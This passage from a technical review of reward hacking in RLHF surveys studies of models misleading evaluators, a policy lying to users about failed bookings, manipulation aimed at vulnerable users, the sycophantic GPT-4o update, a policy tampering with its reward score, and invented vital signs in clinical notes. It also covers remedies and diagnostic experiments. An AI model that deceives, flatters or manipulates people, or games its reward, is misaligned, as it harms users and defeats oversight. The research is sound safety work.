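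Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how much training can increase such mistakes. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering model had to pick one of two possible answers and argue for it. They tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots' replies. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own.

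The evaluators were 35 people with experience in reading tasks, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning. The researchers checked the evaluators' verdicts on reading answers against answers agreed on by readers without a time limit, and their verdicts on programs against each problem's full set of tests.

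| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models became much more convincing but hardly more accurate. They invented more plausible evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, a program that passed 26.8% of the full tests fooled its evaluator, while an earlier program that passed 58.3% failed the first test the evaluator tried. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so lack of effort doesn't explain their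 errors.

With two possible answers per question, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. If engineers had used those verdicts as new labels, more than half would have been wrong, and collecting more of them wouldn't have helped. Wen and colleagues didn't retrain on the verdicts, so their experiment can't show what a second round would have done. The short time limit may also have raised the error rates. The people who judged arguments for the reward model had no such limit.

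### Fresh feedback from users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran several rounds of training with users simulated by language models. In each round they collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the latest policy and trained directly on them, so there was no separate reward model to go out of date. Their main policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and behaved well in most settings at first. Within a few rounds it was lying to users about failed bookings, because users gave bad ratings when it admitted an error. It also encouraged drug use, theft and violence when users wanted support for those plans. Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behavior.

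In an experiment with therapy-style conversations, only 2% of users were likely to reward harmful encouragement. The policy learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions, gave them harmful encouragement, and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

A made-up example shows why average ratings can miss this. Suppose ordinary users approve of honest replies 70% of the time, while vulnerable users approve of honest replies 20% of the time and harmful encouragement 90% of the time. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a policy that is honest with everyone gets 69.0% approval, and one that gives harmful encouragement only to vulnerable users gets 70.4%. The average rises by only 1.4 points, but approval in conversations with vulnerable users rises by 70 points, so training can strongly reinforce the behavior.

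Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It improved the models' scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made them look safer than they were. The researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward the harmful behavior, so the study can't show how often real people would reward it. Still, the results show that keeping feedback up to date gives little protection when the feedback rewards harm.

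Before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI let a small number of users try it, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. This feedback was up to date, since it concerned the model that OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI's other evaluations also generally looked good, although none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users.

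OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so a changing standard doesn't explain this failure well. The ratings measured whether people liked a reply, which isn't always the same as whether it was good for them. OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a 2025 post on its community forum).

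OpenAI's account is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The update changed several things at once, including the use of memory and newer data, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. It also noted that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which may have made flattery more harmful. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block releases over behavior problems, even when tests with users look good.

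### Giving raters better information

Retraining may still work despite these failures if engineers can improve the judgements that go into it. In the robot hand case, each comparison gave raters too little information to judge depth. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene.

Another experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this approach. When they used true correctness as the reward, the models gave more correct answers and were much less likely to mislead evaluators when they were wrong. Whether reinforcement learning made the models misleading therefore depended on the reward. More accurate judgements should reduce the problem to the extent that they bring the reward closer to correctness.

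It is less clear how to make people's judgements that accurate. Researchers have tried splitting tasks into smaller parts, generating test cases, and having language models write critiques or debate each other. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies hadn't tested these methods on errors that mislead people. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. An earlier version had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The detector did little better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead through ordinary training.

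Results from 2026 are somewhat encouraging. Rentschler and Roberts kept training stable by giving their evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the math problems. The penalties in Dynalize also add information that an ordinary rater lacks, because the model that writes them can see patterns across many replies. But the evaluator in both cases was a language model, so the results don't show how much the same help would improve human judgement.

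Expert raters aren't a complete answer either. The counseling reward model was trained on the judgements of clinical psychologists, and the policy still exploited it. The psychologists may still have judged well, because a reward model can extrapolate badly even from accurate labels. But Baldo and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues in which psychiatrists agreed poorly about the quality of language models' replies, even with shared, calibrated criteria. More information about a reply can't correct a rater's error if experts don't agree on the correct judgement.

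An assistant can also have blind spots. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the policy learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often let these conversations through.

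## Telling the three diagnoses apart

Different causes can lead to the same bad output. A chatbot may flatter its users because the reward model overrates flattery, because the raters enjoyed it, or because no training conversation separated flattery from help. An engineer who wants to choose a remedy first needs to know where the fault lies:

- The stated objective may be wrong, so that the reward model, or the instructions behind it, favors the wrong outputs.
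- The channel that delivers the reward may be corrupt, so that the reward used in training differs from what the intended standard would give.
- The policy may have learned the wrong goal from correct rewards, because another goal would have earned the same rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) covers the second kind of fault. Its examples include a buggy evaluation program, a deceived supervisor, and an agent that hijacks the reward channel to give itself the maximum reward. Corrupt rewards are harder to learn from than noisy ones because they may be biased.

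In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that stay capable in new situations but pursue a goal their designers didn't intend. This can happen when a feature of the environment predicts reward during training but not afterwards. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), goal misgeneralization requires either training situations with too little variety or a proxy that tracks the intended goal only in training.

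### Six hard cases

The table applies the three remedies to six cases.

| Case | KL penalty | Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | Retraining | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reward model prefers longer answers | Slows the growth in length, but the reference policy already writes some long answers | Fails, because the members agree | Works if raters mark down padding | Objective |
| One reward model has a glitch | Works if the reference policy rarely triggers the glitch | Works, because the other members give low scores | Works once labeled outputs include the glitch | Objective, or channel if the glitch is a software bug |
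| An output fools the rater | Works only if the reference policy rarely produces such outputs | Fails, because every member learns from the fooled rater | Fails until the rater gets better information | Channel or objective |
| Designers revise the standard after training | Fails, and may hold the policy to the old standard | Fails, because the members agree on the old standard | Works if engineers discard or relabel outdated judgements | Objective |
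| The policy alters the recorded score | Weak, because a large enough score outweighs the penalty | Fails if the policy alters the combined score | Fails, because the policy can alter the new score too | Channel |
| The policy learned to flatter because training never separated flattery from help | Slows the learning of flattery and help alike | Fails, because the scores were correct | Works only if new prompts separate the two and the policy trains on them | Learned goal, or objective if the reward model learned the same confusion |

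A case in which the rater is fooled fits two classes, channel fault and wrong objective. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* would count the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball as a channel fault, because it deceived its supervisors. But once a reward model has learned from the supervisors' mistakes, the objective is also wrong, and the policy gets the reward even when nobody is watching.

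None of the three diagnoses covers a policy that changes the reward model's score before training uses it. They concern how well the reward model scores outputs, and in this case the reward model may be accurate. The KL penalty offers little protection, because a policy that can record any score can record one high enough to outweigh the penalty.

Flattery is the hardest case to classify, because a reward model can also learn to reward flattery from comparisons that never separated it from help. Leike and colleagues point out that when the reward model is trained separately, its alignment can be checked separately from the policy's. An engineer could write a conversation in which the user is clearly wrong and have the reward model score both a flattering reply and an honest one. If the flattering reply scores higher, the objective is at fault. If the honest reply scores higher but the policy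 still flatters, the policy has learned the wrong goal.

The same uncertainty affects real systems. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, competently answered questions its developers hadn't meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses a conjecture that the cause was a wrongly learned goal rather than a wrong reward, but the behavior alone fits both explanations. The paper also warns that fixes that usually improve generalization can backfire. If a policy plans with a biased reward model, better predictions about the world make it more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

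### Four measurements

When the reward model is at fault, four measurements can help tell the diagnoses apart. The table gives each diagnosis in its simplest form, assuming the noise is equally large for all outputs.

| Measurement | The reward model is valid only locally | Its scores are noisy | It is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward at a given KL divergence | About the same however the policy got there | Higher with a larger ensemble | Higher after retraining |
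| Ensemble disagreement on exploits | No firm prediction | Higher than on equally unusual good outputs | No firm prediction |
| Reweighting old labels | Helps if old outputs resemble current ones | No better than refitting without weights | Helps with covariate shift, but not if the standard has changed |
| New labels from the same raters | Help most on outputs far from the reference policy's | Help about equally on any outputs | Help most on current outputs, or on any outputs if the standard has changed |

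The local validity and covariate shift diagnoses lead to nearly the same predictions, because both place the error outside the reward model's training data. They differ mainly in the remedy, which is to keep the policy near the existing data under local validity and to collect new training data from the policy's outputs under covariate shift.

One experiment could take all four measurements. It would use a gold model as the true standard, as Gao and colleagues did, but the gold model would supply the labels in only half the runs. In the other half, the rater would be a copy of the gold model with a planted bias, such as an extra half point for every 100 words.

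In the first round, researchers would train policies until gold reward had clearly peaked and fallen, saving copies at 10, 25, 50 and 100 nats. They would do this with and without a KL penalty, and with either a single reward model or the average of five that differ in pretraining. They would then refit the reward models in five ways and train a new policy from the initial model against each:

- Plain refit: the old comparisons with new random seeds.
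- Weighted refit: the old comparisons, with more weight on those that resemble the policy's current outputs.
- Old-output labels: the old comparisons plus 5,000 new ones between outputs of the reference policy.
- Current-output labels: the old comparisons plus 5,000 new ones between the policy's current outputs.
- Gold labels: the same current outputs, judged by the unbiased gold model. Only the runs with biased raters need this version.

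That makes nine combinations of raters and refits. With two reward sources, two penalty settings and three random seeds, the second round would take 108 runs.

Local validity would lose support if policies trained with and without a penalty had clearly different gold rewards at the same KL divergence. KL divergence would then be a poor guide to error, and another property, such as the sharpness of the reward around an output, might predict error better. In the sweep by Gao and colleagues, penalized and unpenalized runs followed the same curve, which is consistent with local validity.

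Testing the measurement-error diagnosis requires comparing the ensemble's disagreement on exploits with its disagreement on good outputs that are about as improbable under the reference policy. Without that match, high disagreement on exploits might only reflect how unfamiliar they are. The diagnosis would lose support if disagreement were no higher on the exploits than on the good outputs, or if optimizing the ensemble's average score lost as much gold reward as optimizing a single model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues found exploits that all of their reward models scored highly, which already counts against measurement error as a complete explanation.

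The case for covariate shift would be weaker if the weighted refit did no better than a plain one and labels on current outputs did no better than labels on old outputs. The study of off-policy correction didn't include a plain refit, so it couldn't compare the two refits. If labels on current outputs removed the old exploits but gold reward fell again because of new ones, that would support the diagnosis of a contest between the policy and its raters.

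The biased raters are a check on the method. If gold labels helped but the biased raters' labels didn't, that result would correctly show that the raters caused the failure, and none of the three diagnoses would be enough to explain it.

A fixed gold model can't reveal a changing standard, but a real project can test for one cheaply by having raters judge a sample of old pairs again. Suppose raters who judge the same pair twice in a week agree with themselves 80% of the time. If their new judgements also match last year's 80% of the time, the standard probably hasn't changed. A match of only 65% would suggest that it has, or that the project has hired different kinds of raters.

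### When uncertainty is a distance

The experiment works best if the diagnoses make different predictions, but in some reward models they coincide. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, r(y) = θᵀφ(y), where φ(y) lists the features of output y and θ lists their weights. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, show that the uncertainty penalty is then a distance from the training data. Their derivation has three steps:

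1. Training on N comparisons gives estimated weights θ̂. A standard result limits how far they can be from the true weights: (θ − θ̂)ᵀΣ(θ − θ̂) ≤ B for some number B. The matrix Σ is the sum of (φ(y₁) − φ(y₀))(φ(y₁) − φ(y₀))ᵀ over all comparisons, so it plays the part of H in the earlier formula from *RewardUQ*.
2. A pessimistic engineer scores each output using the least favorable weights within that limit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this score is θ̂ᵀφ − √B · √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ). The amount subtracted is the uncertainty penalty.
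3. If the outputs in each comparison are independent samples from the reference policy, Σ is about 2N times the covariance matrix C of that policy's features. If those features also average zero, √(φᵀC⁻¹φ) is the output's Mahalanobis distance from the reference policy's outputs. This distance counts standard deviations and allows for correlations between features.

The uncertainty √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) therefore equals the Mahalanobis distance divided by √(2N). Suppose two uncorrelated features, length and politeness, have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 under the reference policy, and there are 100 comparisons. An output two points above average in length is at distance 1 and has an uncertainty of 0.07, while one two points above average in politeness is at distance 4 and has an uncertainty of 0.28.

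KL divergence can measure the same distance. Suppose the features are normally distributed under the reference policy, and the trained policy is the exact optimum for a linear reward with a KL penalty. Training then shifts the mean of the features but not their spread, and the KL divergence is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two means. A policy whose average output is at distance 4 has a divergence of 8 nats.

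New labels reduce the same uncertainty. In the example, the entries of Σ for length and politeness are 800 and 50. Fifty new comparisons between outputs that differ by two points in politeness would raise the politeness entry to 250 and reduce the uncertainty of the very polite output from 0.28 to 0.13.

In this setting, the proposed experiment would not easily separate the diagnoses. Label noise produces the most uncertainty about outputs far from the data. Ensemble disagreement therefore rises with KL divergence, and labels on current outputs help most, even if noise is the only problem. An ensemble shows this uncertainty only if its members train on different samples of comparisons. A linear reward model normally has a single best fit to its data, so five members that differ only in random seed would be identical.

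The derivation also takes some shortcuts. At the end, Miao and colleagues choose to subtract the average features from φ so that distance starts from a typical output. This is a natural choice because comparisons show only differences in score. They also treat the worst case for each output as equal to the worst case for the whole policy, although the per-output version is usually more pessimistic. If half of a policy's outputs have a feature value of +1 and half have −1, an error in that feature's weight cancels on average, but the penalty still applies to every output.

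### When features are learned

The equivalence can fail for a neural reward model because the model learns its features from data. The formula includes only uncertainty about the weights, but training with another seed might also produce different features. The learned features may also miss whatever makes an exploit bad, and they may include irrelevant details that make a harmless output look unusual.

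Miao and colleagues found that the outputs farthest from the rest in a standard reward model's feature space weren't reliably the exploits. They therefore trained a different kind of reward model, InfoRM, which compresses each output into 128 or 256 numerical features. The training objective rewards features for helping to predict the raters' choices and penalizes any other information they carry.

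Exploits did stand out in InfoRM's feature space in tests of policies based on four language models, using prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 had identified these exploits by looking for heavy repetition, needless caution and irrelevant content, so the finding may not extend to subtler ones. The proof also assumes that the score is a weighted sum of the features, whereas InfoRM computes it from them with a small neural network.

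The researchers then penalized each output's Mahalanobis distance in this space. The fairest comparison used InfoRM with either this penalty or a KL penalty whose strength they tuned by hand. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy each way. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the distance-penalty policy's replies in 57.0% of comparisons and the KL-penalty policy's in 13.0%, and the rest were ties. On harmlessness prompts, the difference was much smaller, at 30.0% to 24.2%.

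For policies trained this way, distance in a suitable feature space was therefore a better basis for a penalty than KL divergence. The result supports the idea that reward models fail far from their data, but it depends on features that distinguish exploits from other unusual outputs. An experiment to separate uncertainty from distance should include outputs where the two differ, such as unusual replies that deserve a high score and ordinary-looking ones that don't.

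### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Some methods combine the diagnoses. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes Max-Min, which trains against the worst reward function consistent with a correlation r. This method combines local validity with pessimism about uncertain rewards.

Let G be the policy's gain in proxy reward, in units of its standard deviation under the reference policy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, as in the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues. The smallest possible gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is

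r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²).

The formula comes from splitting the policy's change in behavior into two parts. One part follows the proxy, and the known correlation determines its true value. The other is unrelated to the proxy, and under the worst reward function it does as much harm as the correlation allows.

In the earlier example, r = 0.8 and G = 2. At χ² = 4, this is the largest possible proxy gain, so there is no unrelated part and the true gain is exactly 1.6, whereas the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees only 1.0. At χ² = 16, the worst case is a loss of 0.48, close to the 0.5 their bound allows. The new formula therefore improves on their bound most when a policy's proxy gain is near the maximum for its divergence.

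The worst case can be arbitrarily bad in situations the reference policy never reaches, so the method needs a good estimate of how often each policy reaches them. Laidlaw and colleagues' method uses a network to make such estimates. When the researchers trained that network more thoroughly, the resulting traffic policy spent about half as much time in situations the reference policy hadn't visited.

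Max-Min did much better than Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method in the worst case, but not always under the true reward. In the chat task, a language model with 70 million parameters provided the proxy reward and one with 8 billion provided the true reward. Max-Min's worst-case score was −0.10, compared with −1.84 for the earlier method, but its true reward was 16.32, compared with 16.51 for the earlier method, 16.12 for an ensemble and 15.97 for the reference policy. Across five tasks, Max-Min earned more true reward than the earlier method in pandemic rules and glucose control and less in chat, traffic and tomato watering.

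Each method had an advantage in these comparisons. Max-Min maximizes the worst-case score, so its lead on that score is unsurprising. The earlier method's penalty was tuned using the true reward, which an engineer usually can't measure, while Max-Min's setting was chosen by worst-case score.

Max-Min's performance depends heavily on the choice of r. In tomato watering, the reference policy scored 5.96. Max-Min scored between 6.65 and 8.24 for r from 0.2 to 0.6, but only 0.13 at r = 0.1 and 0.16 at r = 0.7. An engineer with no estimate of the correlation could easily end up with a policy worse than the reference policy. The paper suggests starting with a moderate value of r.

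Max-Min can be less cautious when more is known about the true reward. One variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the pandemic task, it achieved a true reward of −9.90, compared with −11.01 for ordinary Max-Min. The variant also identifies the most damaging weights, which can help designers find weak points in the proxy. Its advantage depends on having the right features. In the traffic task, its worst-case score was 0.20 when the true reward used the proxy's own features, but −0.12 when it used commute time, which the proxy didn't include. Ordinary Max-Min scored −0.06 in both tests.

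### Choosing what to label before training

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, combine retraining with uncertainty about where training will lead. Their method, envelope sampling, tries to find the likely exploits in advance:

1. Train a policy against the current judge, or approximate one.
2. Sample outputs from this policy, and keep each with a probability that is higher for outputs it rarely produces.
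3. Have experts label the kept outputs, and use the labels to correct the judge.
4. Train a new policy from the initial model against the corrected judge.

The theory assumes that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie within a set distance of the current judge. Each reward function within that distance would lead to a different policy. For each output, the method takes the highest probability that any of these policies would give it, then scales these probabilities to sum to one. The resulting distribution is called the envelope, and experts should label outputs sampled from it.

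Suppose there are two kinds of output and two possible policies. One policy produces the first kind 90% of the time and the second kind 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. The envelope gives each kind half of the labels, so neither policy produces either kind more than 1.8 times as often as it appears among the labels. If experts labeled only the first policy's outputs, the second policy would produce one kind nine times as often as it appears among the labels. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the final policy's shortfall is at most proportional to this ratio, between how often the policy produces an output and how often it is labeled, times the variance of the judge's remaining error on the labeled distribution. The envelope minimizes the largest possible ratio.

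One test of the method used clinical notes written from transcripts of medical visits. The judge scored notes for completeness, so the policy could raise its score by inventing vital signs such as blood pressure. A language model then rewrote the judge's instructions using eight labeled notes. When those notes came from the initial policy, 19.8% of the final policy's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. When they came from the envelope, only 1.0% did, compared with 1.6% before training. The 19.8% figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 4.7% to 42.2%, but a single run with older models also showed a large difference, 17.4% against 0.2%.

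In another test, a language model answered trivia questions from users who believed a wrong answer, and a judge was instructed to reward agreement with the user. The researchers calculated the optimal policy exactly instead of training one. Optimizing against the uncorrected judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 labels, the error rate was still above 33% if the labeled answers came from the initial model, but 2.1% if they came from the envelope. The objective was at fault because the judge itself rewarded flattery. If the judge had been accurate and the policy had learned the wrong goal, the judge would have had no error for labels to correct.

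Within each test, the two sets of labels were the same size and came from the same source, so the improvement came from the choice of outputs. This resembles the proposed comparison between old-output and current-output labels. The result counts against the simple form of the measurement-error diagnosis, under which the choice of outputs should matter little. It doesn't show how well the method works with human raters, because a language model stood in for the physicians and the trivia questions had known answers. The theory also assumes that expert labels are correct.

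Standard retraining, which labels the optimized policy's outputs without favoring rare ones, was a stronger baseline. In the trivia test, it reached an error rate of 4.8% after 256 labels. In a shorter version of the clinical test, it produced 1 note in 192 with three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for labels from the initial policy. Its notes also contained fewer unsupported claims than the envelope's.

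Dandapanthula and colleagues simulated four bad outputs that the judge overrated to different degrees, and the envelope had a clear advantage. The optimized policy concentrated on the most overrated output, so labeling its outputs corrected that error and left the other three for later rounds, as the contest diagnosis predicts. In contrast, 64 labels from the envelope corrected nearly all the damage in a single round.
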